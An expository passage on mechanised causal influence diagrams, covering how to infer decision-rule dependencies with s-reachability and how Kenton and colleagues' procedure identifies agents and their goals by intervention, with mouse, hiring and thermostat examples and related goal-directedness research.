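Jørgensen and colleagues instead define mechanism variables whose values are parameters, which they consider more natural for agents whose strategies are neural networks. The value of D̃ is then the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A researcher can measure it exactly by copying a file and set it by loading one. But different weights can produce the same behaviour, and two training runs with different random starting points usually end with different weights. A change in the weights after the cheese moves is therefore not evidence that the cheese affected the rule. The researcher would have to train many networks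 with the cheese in each place and compare how they behave, which takes little compute for the simulated mouse but a great deal for a large model.

Loading a file also helps only if someone already has weights that implement the desired rule. Developers can try to teach a language model a new rule by training it further on examples, but this may change other behaviour and may fail on untested inputs. A filter that overrides the model's replies is more predictable, but it sets the combined rule of the model and filter and leaves the model's own rule unchanged.

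Interventions on the other mechanisms are ambiguous too, because developers train large models in stages, such as text prediction followed by reinforcement learning. A researcher who changes the reward could repeat only the last stage or all of them, and the resulting policies might differ. The edge Ũ → D̃ has a definite meaning only once the researcher specifies which stages to repeat.

A model can also change its behaviour without retraining. Suppose a language model with fixed weights plays the mouse, reads a note saying that the cheese is now on the left, and goes left. If the diagram includes the note as a variable, the note is an observation with an information edge into D, and D̃, the mapping from notes to moves, is unchanged. If the diagram omits the note, the same event counts as a change in D̃. Researchers who test for agents by looking for changes in D̃ need to decide whether to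 include the note before they run the experiment, because the result depends on it.

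## Working out what a decision rule depends on

A modeller who already knows the decision problem can find the edges into D̃ from the arrows and node labels in the influence diagram, without using any probabilities or payoffs. Finding them by experiment may require retraining a network many times.

### Strategic relevance and s-reachability

A mechanism is strategically relevant to D̃ if, for at least one choice of probabilities and payoffs, changing it alone can make an optimal decision rule suboptimal. Lowering q from 0.9 to 0.8 doesn't change the learning mouse's best rule, but lowering it to 0.1 does, and one such case is enough. A technical clause excludes changes that matter only because the rule prescribed poor actions for observations that previously had probability zero. Koller and Milch defined relevance between decision rules, and Hammond and colleagues extended it to all mechanisms.

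Suppose the agent has made its observations pa and is considering an act d. It should pick the act with the highest value of

E[U | d, pa] = Σ u × Pr(u | d, pa),

where U now covers only the agent's utilities downstream of D, since its choice can't affect the others. A mechanism can change the best act only if it can change Pr(u | d, pa). Koller and Milch's graphical test for this is called s-reachability. To test a variable V:

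1. Add a new parent V̂ to V, standing for its mechanism.
2. Treat the decision D and everything the agent observes before it as known.
3. Check whether V̂ is d-connected to any of the agent's utilities downstream of D, meaning that at least one path between them is open.

If a path is open, V is s-reachable from D, and the modeller draws the edge Ṽ → D̃. Some choice of numbers makes the mechanism relevant exactly when a path is open. The test is also fast, with a running time that grows only in proportion to the number of variables and arrows (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023, *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*).

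### Three mice

In the original diagram, D → X → U, the mouse observes nothing, so only D counts as known. The new parent of X has the path X̂ → X → U, which is open because the mouse doesn't know where it will land. The new parent of U has an edge directly to U. Both tests succeed, so we add the edges X̃ → D̃ and Ũ → D̃, which match those found earlier from the expected-utility formula.

Suppose the mouse can see the cheese before it moves. The cheese needs its own node C, with an arrow to U and an information edge to D. The probability q that the cheese is on the right becomes the value of C̃, while Ũ specifies only that the mouse scores 1 for being in the same square as the cheese. Two paths lead from Ĉ to U: Ĉ → C → U and Ĉ → C → D → X → U. The mouse's observation of C blocks both, so there is no edge C̃ → D̃. Without the information edge, the first path would be open and the modeller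 would draw C̃ → D̃.

If p = 0.75, the mouse should head for the cheese wherever it is, and it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 for every value of q. In other cases, q changes the mouse's chance of success without changing its best decision. For example, suppose the floor makes the mouse slip half the time when it goes left and never when it goes right. Heading for the cheese is still best, but it succeeds with probability 0.95 when q = 0.9 and 0.55 when q = 0.1.

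A third mouse can't see the cheese but can smell it, and the smell S points to the correct side 80% of the time. The information edge now comes from S, so the path Ĉ → C → U is open again and the best decision rule depends on q again. If q = 0.9 and the smell points left, the cheese is still on the right with probability 0.18/0.26, or about 0.69, so with p = 0.75 the mouse should ignore the smell. If q = 0.5, it should go to the side the smell points to.

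The accuracy of the smell matters too, although S affects the utility only through the mouse's choice. The relevant path is Ŝ → S ← C → U, which is open because the mouse observes the collider S. When q = 0.9 and the smell comes from the left, raising the accuracy from 80% to 95% lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right to about 0.32, so the mouse should go left.

The hiring system's rule depends on the worker's rule for the same reason. The path runs from the new parent of G through G ← T to the firm's utility, and it is open because the system observes education but not temperament. Fox and colleagues remark that this dependence is less obvious than the worker's dependence on the employer.

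### Observations that never occur

The best-response formula averages over everything that might happen, so what a rule prescribes for an observation of probability zero doesn't affect whether it is a best response. Suppose q = 1, so the cheese is always on the right. For the mouse that sees the cheese, "always go right" and "head for the cheese" are then both best responses, but at q = 0.9 only "head for the cheese" is. The set of best responses therefore depends on q, so under plain best response the edge C̃ → D̃ has to stay.

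Hammond and colleagues therefore give a second condition for best response. If at least one of the agent's utilities is downstream of D, the modeller also draws Ṽ → D̃ when V̂ is d-connected to the agent's observations without conditioning on any variables. This condition identifies mechanisms that could affect which observations have probability zero.

Subgame-perfect play is a stricter assumption. As Kenton and colleagues use the term, it requires the agent's rule to be optimal for every possible observation, including those that never occur. The mouse must plan to head for the cheese whichever side it is on, even when q = 1, so the extra edge disappears. The s-reachability test alone gives the right graph for this kind of agent.

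In the hiring game, eight edges into the two decision rules are possible:

| Mechanism | Edge to the worker's rule? | Edge to the system's rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Share of hard-working people, T̃ | Only under plain best response | Yes |
| Worker's rule, G̃ | – | Yes |
| System's rule, H̃ | Yes | – |
| Worker's utility | Yes | No |
| Firm's utility | No | Yes |

The edge in the first row exists because any rule for lazy workers would be a best response if every worker were hard-working. The worker has no direct reason to consider the firm's utility, because changing the firm's payoffs can change what the worker should do only by changing the hiring rule, which the test holds fixed.

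An agent's plan for a situation that never arises can affect what other agents do. In one of Hammond and colleagues' examples, a warehouse robot can move quickly, which risks breaking things, or slowly, which doesn't. A second robot sees this choice and decides whether to patrol. Patrolling lets it repair breakages, but it may get in the first robot's way. In one Nash equilibrium, the second robot patrols whatever the first does, and the first moves quickly because its expected payoff is 2, compared with 1 for moving slowly. But if the first robot did move slowly, there would be nothing to repair, and the second would get 5 for patrolling and 6 for not patrolling. Subgame perfection rules out this equilibrium because it depends on the second robot's threat to patrol even if the first moves slowly, which it would have no reason to carry out.

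The relevance edges also show which parts of a game can be solved first. Suppose the firm now cares only whether the people it hires have studied, instead of their temperament. The firm's utility loses its arrow from T and gains one from G. The system observes G, so every path from the worker's rule to the firm's utility is closed, and the cycle between the two rules disappears. The modeller can work out the best hiring rule first and then the worker's best response to it. Hammond and colleagues point out that a game tree would not reveal this division, because the system still can't tell which type of worker it faces. According to Fox, solving a game in such pieces is, in the best case, exponentially faster than solving its tree.

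### Converting a diagram and converting it back

Kenton and colleagues combine these tests in an algorithm called Mechanism Identification. It takes a causal influence diagram or causal game and does the following:

1. Give every variable V a mechanism Ṽ and draw the functional edge Ṽ → V.
2. For every decision D and every other variable V, run the s-reachability test, and draw Ṽ → D̃ if it succeeds.
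3. Mark Ṽ → D̃ as terminal, meaning that the agent cares about V for its own sake, if V is one of that agent's utilities and a directed path runs from D to V without passing through another of them.

For the original mouse, the algorithm reproduces the mechanised graph built earlier and marks Ũ → D̃ as terminal.

The output is correct only if, among other things, agents play subgame-perfectly and break ties in a fixed order, and each mechanism can be set to any deterministic function of its variable's parents. The last condition can easily fail. If the floor is never so icy that p falls to one half, the mouse's best rule never depends on p. The algorithm would still draw X̃ → D̃, but no available experiment would reveal that edge.

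A companion algorithm, Agency Identification, converts a mechanised diagram back into an ordinary one. It uses the terminal edges to identify the decisions and utilities, then discards the mechanisms. Kenton and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, mechanising a diagram and converting it back always returns the same diagram (their Theorem 2). The node labels and the terminal edges therefore record the same facts about who decides and what they want.

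A round trip that starts from a mechanised graph needs an extra condition (Theorem 3). Besides coming from a game that meets the assumptions, the graph must have a terminal edge into every mechanism with an incoming mechanism edge. In effect, only decision rules may have causes. Otherwise information is lost, because an ordinary diagram cannot show that one non-decision mechanism depends on another.

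For example, suppose an experimenter checks the floor before placing the cheese. The experimenter puts it on the right with probability 0.9 if p is above one half, and on the left with probability 0.9 otherwise. The mechanised graph then has an edge X̃ → Ũ. Converting this graph to the diagram D → X → U and back deletes that edge but keeps the two edges into D̃.

The deletion changes what the graph predicts. Suppose someone makes the floor so slippery that p = 0.25. The experimenter responds by moving the cheese to the left, so the mouse should keep aiming right and slide left into it, and its chance of cheese stays at 0.7. A modeller with the reconstructed graph would leave q at 0.9 and wrongly expect the mouse to start aiming left.

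### Agents that forget

An agent has perfect recall if, at each decision, it remembers all its earlier decisions and what it observed when making them. In the diagram, each decision then has information edges from all the agent's earlier decisions and from the observations made at them. Sufficient recall, the condition Koller and Milch's equilibrium guarantee relies on, is weaker and only rules out cycles among the agent's own decision rules.

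The agent that chooses left or right twice and forgets its first choice lacks both. Its two decisions, D₁ and D₂, each have an arrow to the utility, but there is no arrow between them. When the test treats D₂ as known, the path from the new parent of D₁ through D₁ to the utility is open, and the same is true with the decisions swapped. Each rule is therefore relevant to the other. If the agent remembers its first choice, there is an information edge from D₁ to D₂. The test for the second rule then treats D₁ as known too, which blocks the path, so the second rule no longer depends on the first. The agent can first work out that it should repeat its first choice, and then that it should start by going right.

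An agent can forget an earlier choice and still have sufficient recall if that choice is irrelevant to the later one. For example, someone who chooses a breakfast and later a route to work, with a separate utility for each, has sufficient recall even if they forget what they chose for breakfast.

Fox and colleagues distinguish two kinds of imperfect recall. A forgetful agent doesn't remember what it chose or observed, while an absent-minded agent doesn't know whether it has already made a decision. The two can have the same object-level diagram, but their mechanised graphs differ. A forgetful agent has a separate rule for each decision, whereas an absent-minded agent has one rule with arrows to two or more decisions, and each arrow represents a separate draw from the same distribution. Letting decisions share a rule relaxes the requirement that every variable have its own mechanism.

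Both kinds can leave a game without a Nash equilibrium in which agents randomise separately at each decision. In one example, Bob plays the coin-matching game against Alice, but has to submit his move in advance and confirm it on the day. He loses if the two moves differ. Bob is forgetful and can't remember on the day what he submitted. Whatever Alice does, his best policy is to play the same side both times, because his moves would often differ if he randomised separately. But Alice can beat any fixed choice, and Bob would then want to switch.

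The cycle between Bob's two rules hides part of this problem. Suppose Alice and Bob choose every move by flipping a fair coin. Changing either of Bob's rules alone doesn't change his chance of winning, so each rule satisfies the best-response formula. But he wins a quarter of the time, and could win half the time if he changed both rules to always play heads.

Bob would have an equilibrium policy if he could flip a single coin before the game and follow the result both times. Game theorists call this a mixed policy, and Fox and colleagues represent it with an extra node that has arrows to all the agent's decisions. Every game of this kind has an equilibrium in mixed policies. If the edges among all the agents' decision rules form no cycle, the game also has an equilibrium without randomness. This condition is stronger than sufficient recall, but it isn't necessary, since the hiring game has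 a cycle and still has equilibria without randomness.

An absent-minded agent can do worse with a mixed policy, which randomises once at the start, than with a behavioural policy, which randomises at each decision. Fox and colleagues use the well-known puzzle of a driver who passes two identical exits and can't tell which one she has reached. The first exit is worth 0, the second 4, and driving past both 1. If she chooses between exiting and driving on before she sets out, she either takes the first exit or misses both, so she gets at most 1. If she instead exits with probability 1/3 each time, she gets 2/3 × 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 2/3 × 1 = 4/3 on average. She has only one decision rule, so her graph has no cycle between separate rules, and the acyclicity test for sufficient recall doesn't apply to her.

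Many reinforcement learning systems are also absent-minded in this sense. Their policy depends only on the current state, and in the same way at every time step, so it is a single decision rule with an arrow to every action. Fox and colleagues note that games between such systems that never end may have no equilibrium in policies of this kind.

Drawing the mechanised graph is much easier than solving the game. Checking whether a game has sufficient recall takes polynomial time. When a game lacks sufficient recall, deciding whether an equilibrium with separate randomisation exists is NEXPTIME-hard, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time for every game.

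### Software

The Causal Incentives project's *PyCID* is an open-source Python library for influence diagrams with one or more agents. The user lists the arrows, marks the decisions and utilities, and supplies the probabilities and payoffs. The library can then find optimal policies, subgames, Nash equilibria and subgame-perfect equilibria. It can also calculate the effects of interventions and, in diagrams with a single decision, check graphical criteria for incentives. Its feature list does not include Kenton and colleagues' algorithms for converting between diagrams and mechanised graphs.

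Development of PyCID seems to have stopped. At the start of December 2026, the latest version was 0.8.2, released in September 2023. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, lists the library as an alpha version and recorded no code changes or activity on reported issues in the 90 days before mid-August 2025. Benthall and Lujan (2026), in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, cite PyCID as an implementation of earlier work, but they are building their own library, scikit-agent, for models that can also include constraints on decisions and repeated periods. Their framework covers only one agent so far, and they plan to extend it to several.

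## Finding agents by experiment

The s-reachability test requires a diagram with the decisions and utilities already marked. In an unfamiliar system, such as a neural network inside a larger product, a modeller may not know which variables these are. Kenton and colleagues propose identifying them by experiment. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently, and experiments can test for this.

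For example, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change that price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. Both are well suited to producing a certain result, but only the firm is an agent. Similarly, the mouse that learned to go right is an agent, while the mouse that was born turning right is like the rock. People disagree about what should count as an agent, but with this definition an experimenter at least knows what to change and what to watch.

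Algorithm 1 uses interventions to draw the mechanised graph and mark its terminal edges. Algorithm 2, the Agency Identification algorithm, then uses those marks to find the decisions and utilities and to work out which of them belong to the same agent.

### Finding the edges

Algorithm 1 begins with leave-one-out causal discovery. To test whether W directly causes V, the experimenter sets every variable except V by intervention, then changes only W and checks whether the distribution of V changes. If it changes for at least one setting of the other variables, the experimenter adds the edge W → V to the graph.

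Fixing the other variables excludes indirect effects. The mouse's choice affects its chance of cheese only through its position, so the choice makes no difference once the experimenter has fixed the position. The graph therefore has the edges D → X and X → U, but not D → U.

The method also works when mechanisms form a cycle. In the hiring game, the experimenter can impose a rule on the workers and see how the hiring system adapts, then do the reverse. Each experiment fixes one of the two rules, so it doesn't matter which equilibrium the workers and the system would have reached together.

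The experimenter decides in advance which variables are object-level and which are mechanisms, then tests them all in this way. The algorithm stops with an error if the result doesn't have the form of a mechanised graph, for example because an object-level variable affects a mechanism.

### Terminal edges

An agent that responds to a variable's mechanism might care about the variable itself or only about what it leads to. To find out which, the experimenter cuts the variable off from its effects and checks whether the agent still responds.

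The tool for this is a structural mechanism intervention, which sets a mechanism so that its variable no longer depends on its object-level parents:

Pr(V | pa, do(Ṽ = ṽ)) = Pr(V | do(Ṽ = ṽ)).

For example, tilting the floor so that the mouse always slides left is a structural mechanism intervention on X, and feeding the mouse wherever it lands is one on U. Like other mechanism interventions, these apply in every episode, so the mouse can adapt to them.

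An edge W̃ → Ṽ is terminal if it passes two tests:

1. The experimenter cuts W off from its children, using structural mechanism interventions on them. Ṽ must still respond to W̃ in at least one such setting.
2. The experimenter cuts V off from its children in the same way. Ṽ must not respond to W̃ in any such setting.

Passing the first test means that W matters for more than its effects on other variables in the graph. Passing the second means that V's mechanism adapts because of what V causes. The second test is necessary because of cases like the following. If the experimenter checks how slippery the floor is before placing the cheese, there is an edge X̃ → Ũ. U has no children to cut, so Ũ keeps responding to X̃ and the edge fails the second test. The placement of the cheese responds to the floor, but not because of anything U causes.

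### Running the procedure on the mouse

Suppose the experimenter uses only deterministic mechanisms. A two-valued variable can depend on another in four ways, so there are four possible floors and four ways to place the cheese. The experimenter trains a new mouse in each of the 16 combinations and records the rule it learns. When both choices are equally good, the mouse goes right.

| Floor | Cheese on the right | Cheese on the left | Cheese on both sides | No cheese |
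|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse lands where it aims | Right | Left | Right (tie) | Right (tie) |
| Mouse lands on the opposite side | Left | Right | Right (tie) | Right (tie) |
| Mouse always slides left | Right (tie) | Right (tie) | Right (tie) | Right (tie) |
| Mouse always slides right | Right (tie) | Right (tie) | Right (tie) | Right (tie) |

In the first row, moving the cheese from right to left changes the rule, so there is an edge Ũ → D̃. In the first column, changing the floor so that the mouse lands on the opposite side also changes the rule, so there is an edge X̃ → D̃.

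The edge from Ũ passes both tests. U has no children, so the first test requires no cuts, and the response in the first row is enough to pass it. The second test requires cutting D off from X, as the floors in the last two rows do. On those floors the mouse goes right regardless of where the cheese is, so the edge is terminal.

The edge from X̃ fails the first test. The only child of X is U, and in the last two columns that link is cut, so the mouse's position no longer affects whether it eats. The mouse then goes right on every floor. It adapts to the ice only because its position normally determines whether it gets the cheese.

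Algorithm 2 then labels the variables. A variable is a decision if its mechanism has an incoming terminal edge, and a utility if its mechanism has an outgoing one. All other variables are chance variables. Here D is a decision, U is a utility and X is a chance variable, which matches the original influence diagram. For the mouse with the inborn habit, every cell of the table would contain "Right", so its decision rule would have no incoming edges and the algorithm would find no agent.

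Decisions and utilities belong to the same agent if terminal edges connect their mechanisms, directly or through other mechanisms. In the hiring game, one terminal edge runs from the worker's utility to the worker's rule and another from the firm's utility to the system's rule. No terminal edge joins the two pairs, so the algorithm finds two agents.

The labels also depend on which variables the modeller includes. If the modeller leaves out U, and the cheese stays on the right, X has no children to cut. The edge X̃ → D̃ therefore passes both tests, so the mouse's position is labelled as its utility. In this smaller model, the mouse is an agent that wants to be in the right-hand square.

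### The five assumptions

Behaviour alone cannot show what a system wants. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that every variable counts as an agent with a constant utility, because every rule is a best response when nothing affects the payoff. They relate this to a known problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where researchers try to infer a reward function from behaviour and usually find that several would fit. Kenton and colleagues avoid the problem by making five assumptions:

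1. Agents have separate goals that their decisions can affect. More precisely, draw a line from each decision to every utility of the same agent that it can reach by a directed path without passing through another of that agent's utilities. Each connected piece of the resulting graph must contain the decisions and utilities of exactly one agent, with at least one of each. This allows the algorithm to tell agents apart.
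2. Agents play subgame-perfectly after any mechanism intervention. This ensures that they learn about the intervention and change their rules when it makes another rule better.
3. Each agent breaks ties in a fixed order. Without this, an agent might change its rule for no reason, and the experimenter would mistake the change for adaptation.
4. Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal edges. This prevents the algorithm from labelling other variables as decisions.
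5. The experimenter can set any mechanism to any deterministic function of its variable's parents. This provides the interventions that the tests need, such as the floor that always slides the mouse left.

The fourth assumption comes close to assuming part of the conclusion, since it amounts to the claim that only a decision will look like one. It is reasonable if we call anything that adapts because of its effects a decision. But it gives no independent reason to believe that everything that passes the tests is an agent.

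Learning algorithms can easily violate the third assumption. Suppose the floor always slides the mouse left, so its choice makes no difference, and a simple learning program makes its latest choice more likely in proportion to the reward it received. If the cheese is on the right, the program never gets a reward and keeps choosing as it did at the start. If the cheese is on the left, every choice earns a reward, so the program comes to favour left in some training runs and right in others. The second test would detect this difference, so the edge from Ũ would lose its terminal mark and the agent-finding algorithm would miss the agent. Subtracting the average reward from each reward would remove most of this drift.

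An experimenter who only wants to detect decisions can manage with less. Kenton and colleagues say that the procedure will identify a decision if:

- the model includes the agent's utility, or a variable between the decision and the utility
- that variable matters enough to the agent to shape its behaviour
- some available mechanism intervention changes the agent's best policy
- the agent can respond to that intervention.

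Under these weaker conditions, the algorithm may also label some variables as decisions when they aren't.

### Why the procedure is correct

If a game satisfies all five assumptions, running Algorithm 1 and then Algorithm 2 returns the game's true diagram (Theorem 1). Kenton and colleagues prove this by checking the arrows, the decisions, the utilities and the grouping into agents.

The leave-one-out method finds the arrows among chance and utility variables. Information edges are harder to find, because an agent can ignore what it sees. Suppose a mouse can see the cheese but always goes right. Moving the cheese on one trial wouldn't change the mouse's choice, so the experimenter might conclude that it can't see the cheese. But the fifth assumption allows the experimenter to replace the mouse's rule with "head for the cheese" and watch its choice follow the cheese. The edge therefore shows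 what information is available at the decision, whether or not the agent uses it.

By the first assumption, every decision D has a path to one of the agent's utilities, U. In a simple case, the agent chooses between 0 and 1. The experimenter sets every mechanism on the path to copy the value before it, so that U equals D, and makes everything else ignore D. The agent chooses 1. If the experimenter then inverts the last step, so that U is 1 when D is 0, the agent switches to 0. This response doesn't depend on any children of U, so the edge Ũ → D̃ passes the first test. If the experimenter cuts D off from its children, no choice is better than any other and the agent keeps the same rule, so the edge also passes the second test. The fourth assumption ensures that no chance or utility variable gets an incoming terminal edge.

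A variable that isn't a utility can't have an outgoing terminal edge. Once the experimenter has cut it off from its children, changing its mechanism doesn't affect any agent's expected utility, so agents that change their decision rules only to gain utility won't respond.

The terminal edges thus connect each decision to those of its agent's utilities that it can reach directly. These are the same connections as in the first assumption, so each connected group is one agent.

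### A person and a robot with the same goal

Kenton and colleagues show how the procedure fails without the first assumption. Their example is an assistance game, in which a person and a robot share a utility that depends on a preference only the person knows. Each makes two decisions. The person bases theirs on the preference, and the robot can observe what the person does. All four decisions also affect the utility.

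In a version with one decision each, a person who wants tea or coffee puts out a teacup or a mug, and a robot sees it and pours a drink. Both score 1 if the drink is the one the person wants. An experimenter then reverses the scoring, so that the person and robot each score 1 for the wrong drink. The robot learns to pour the other drink if the person's habits are fixed, and the person learns to put out the other cup if the robot's habits are fixed. Both decision rules respond to the same utility, and both edges are terminal, so Algorithm 2 puts the two decisions in one group. In the full game, it assigns all four decisions to a single agent.

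The mistake affects what a modeller would predict. A single agent choosing both rules would use the cups as a signal. A person and a robot choosing separately might instead get stuck, with the robot always pouring tea and the person always putting out a mug. If people want tea at least half the time, neither could do better by changing only their own rule.

Kenton and colleagues think the mechanised graph is right in this case and that Algorithm 2 groups the decisions wrongly. They suggest that sufficient recall might help to separate the agents. The robot's best rule depends on how the person uses the cups, and the person's best rule depends on how the robot interprets them. The two rules form a cycle, so a single agent making both decisions would lack sufficient recall, which suggests there may be two agents. But the forgetful agent that chooses left or right twice also lacks sufficient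 recall, so this criterion alone would wrongly split it in two.

The first assumption also excludes games in which an agent's utility is not downstream of its act, and the algorithm mislabels variables in those games too.

### The number of experiments

A diagram with n object-level variables has 2n variables once mechanised, and so 2n(2n − 1) possible edges. This gives 30 possible edges for the mouse diagram and 380 for a diagram with ten object-level variables. Kenton and colleagues posted a summary on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. In the comments, Kenton estimated that the running time grows with the square of the number of variables, but said he had not considered the question in great detail.

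This estimate counts pairs of variables. One change in V is enough to show that an edge exists, but to rule out an edge, the experimenter has to try every setting of the other variables, and the number of settings grows exponentially with the number of variables. Even with deterministic mechanisms, the mouse example requires up to 640 combinations of interventions. Most of them need no training because they fix the mouse's rule. The other 128 require only the 16 training runs in the table, because the experimenter can make the object-level interventions after training.

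The method quickly becomes impractical for larger diagrams. Suppose a diagram has one decision without observations and nine other variables, all binary. If each of the nine has one parent, each has four possible deterministic mechanisms, and testing every combination takes 4⁹ = 262,144 training runs. If eight of them have two parents instead, the number rises to about 17 billion.

Several approaches can reduce the work involved. Kenton and colleagues mention faster methods of causal discovery, though these usually require stronger assumptions. An experimenter who built the system may already know the object-level arrows and need to test only the mechanisms. Trying a small sample of settings can show that some edges exist but can't rule out others. Kenton also suggested merging variables. He expected that this usually wouldn't change whether the procedure finds any agents, but might change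 how many it finds or which variables it labels as decisions and utilities.

Ryan Carey, who co-wrote *Agent Incentives*, raised a more basic objection in the same discussion. The variables of a physical system don't come sorted into object-level variables and mechanisms, so the experimenter has to decide what counts as a policy before starting the procedure. Carey concluded that the definition shows how hard it is to identify agents more than it shows how to do so in practice. Tom Everitt, who co-wrote the paper, replied that repeated games give a natural way to sort the variables, as in the slot-machine example. He also said that the main value of the work was to clarify concepts, and that it hardly mattered whether practical algorithms existed.

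### Tests on trained systems

Kenton and colleagues worked through their examples by hand and did not run the procedure on a trained system. Nobody seems to have published a full test of it since, although the experiment with 16 mice would be easy to do with small neural networks. Training 20 networks from different random starting points in each condition would take 320 short runs. Researchers have instead tried related tests of narrower questions.

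Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) give a test for which outcomes a system intends to cause in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if another action would be just as good with that outcome guaranteed. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and she would stop if they were certain to grow anyway. An observer can apply this test without knowing the system's goals by guaranteeing an outcome and checking whether the policy changes. Ward and colleagues prove that the result matches a definition based on the agent's beliefs and utility if the agent is optimal under every intervention and changes its policy only for a strict gain. These conditions resemble the second and third assumptions above.

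They apply the test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. In one, researchers trained a system on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin directly in front of the system, it ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. By this test, it had not intended to get the coin, or at least the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Another system, trained with coins in many places, changed its route to collect them, so it passed the test.

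Ward and colleagues also test OpenAI's language model GPT-4. A user who suspected a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and the model told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, the model recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that the model had intended to get the user to seek medical help. In another test, they instructed the model to make the user say "banana". It stopped hinting if the user had already said the word, but kept hinting if the user had said "apple".

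Another example shows how the test can mislead. The model translated French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that the model intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest two explanations. The model may not have connected the instructions with C-4 until the user named it, in which case the teaching was unintentional. Or it may have known all along but given more weight to avoiding harm once C-4 was mentioned explicitly, in which case the teaching may have been intentional. An experimenter who guarantees an outcome by describing it in a prompt also changes the prompt in other ways, any of which could affect the reply.

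The GPT-4 examples compare individual replies and treat a difference in meaning as a change of policy, so they don't show how often the model would respond in the same way. They also test a different kind of adaptation from Kenton and colleagues' procedure, which tests for changes in the mapping from states to actions. Like the language model that read a note about the cheese, GPT-4 and the CoinRun systems had fixed weights and responded to what they observed. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) calls this contextual adaptation, attributes it to language models, and distinguishes it from parametric adaptation, which changes the mapping.

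An agent's adaptation can also be used to learn about its environment. An algorithm in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) mixes two interventions in different proportions and finds the proportion at which the agent changes its decision. In the original mouse problem, suppose someone leaves the cheese alone in a fraction s of trials and moves it to the left-hand square in the rest. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 when left alone, so the overall probability that it is there is 0.9s. A mouse that adapts goes right when this is above one half, so it switches at s = 5/9. An observer can calculate the 0.9 from this switching point without seeing the cheese. Like Kenton and colleagues' procedure, the algorithm needs access to the agent's policy under each intervention.

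MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, note that Kenton and colleagues' procedure depends on hand-labelled mechanisms and gives only a yes-or-no answer. They propose a graded measure that compares two predictions of a system's behaviour, one assuming the system pursues a given utility with some degree of competence and the other assuming it acts at random. The score is how much more accurate the first prediction is than the second, measured in natural logarithms. For example, a mouse that sees the cheese and heads for it 80% of the time scores 0.19, while one that always heads for it scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

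MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares, where the agent has to reach a goal without being blown off a cliff. As they replaced more of the agent's choices with random ones, from 10% to 90%, the score fell towards zero. In a second experiment, they enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four. The score for pursuing that goal fell even though the agent still acted optimally, because more policies would now succeed, which made success weaker evidence of a goal.

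This measure can't replace the adaptation test, because it depends only on what a system does in one environment. In the original problem, the mouse that learned to go right and the mouse that was born turning right both score 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues could help distinguish a system's real goals from goals that merely fit its behaviour in one setting, but they leave this to future work.

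A failure to adapt is also hard to interpret. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that a system that has a goal may still fail consistently because it lacks the ability to achieve it. The study therefore tests the agent's capabilities first. It then changes the layout of a grid without changing the task's difficulty, and sets tasks with several goals. Likewise, if the mouse keeps going right after the cheese has moved to the left, its network may be indifferent to the cheese, or it may not have trained for long enough to find it.

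## Which systems the definition counts as agents

To apply the adaptation definition, a modeller has to decide where the system ends and what counts as a change of policy. Both choices are easy for the firm that sets prices and the rock in the pipe, but for a thermostat or a language model they can determine whether the system counts as an agent.

### Thermostats and frozen policies

Suppose someone modifies a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches it on whenever the room is cold, so the room gets colder. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat isn't an agent. But if its designers had known about the change, they would probably have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent.

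The same reasoning applies to reinforcement learning. A policy is fixed once training ends, so in general it won't respond to a change in the effects of its actions. Training in the changed environment would have produced a different policy, so the definition counts the training process and the policy together as the agent.

| System | What changes | Response of the system alone | Response if we include its origin |
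|---|---|---|---|
| Rock that rolled into a pipe | The pipe is wider | None | None |
| Thermostat | The heater cools the room | None | Designers build a different thermostat |
| Frozen policy that always goes right | The cheese is on the left | None | Training produces a policy that goes left |
| Person | A shop has moved | Goes to the new address, once told | The same |

If a plumber had chosen the rock to fit the pipe, the first row would change. The plumber would have picked a bigger rock for a wider pipe, so the plumber and rock together would count as an agent.

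Evolution can play the same role as a designer. In the Alignment Forum discussion of the paper, Tom Everitt said that spinal reflexes inherit their agency from evolution, which would have produced other reflexes in another environment. He was interested in a narrower class of "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves. People would qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but ants probably wouldn't.

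Including a system's origin helps explain what its behaviour is for, but it doesn't show how the finished system will respond to something new. Even if a developer knows that training would have taught the mouse to go left, the deployed policy still goes right.

### Language models that adapt in context

A language model may count as an agent even though its weights, like a frozen policy's, are usually fixed once it is in use. Kenton and colleagues count people as agents partly because we can tell them that their actions now have different consequences. If we tell a capable language model in its prompt that the controls have been reversed, so that "left" now moves the mouse right, it can swap its moves. If a message to a person counts as a mechanism intervention, a message to a model seems to count as well.

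As with the note about the cheese, whether the model counts as an agent depends on which mapping we call the decision rule. The message doesn't change the mapping from entire prompts to moves, but it does change the mapping from positions to moves, given everything the model has read so far. If we choose the second mapping as D̃, the model counts as an agent even when we leave its training process out of the analysis.

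A small frozen policy that sees the cheese and heads for it goes left or right depending on where the cheese is, but it doesn't adapt to a change in what its moves do. If the controls were reversed, it would move away from the cheese every time.

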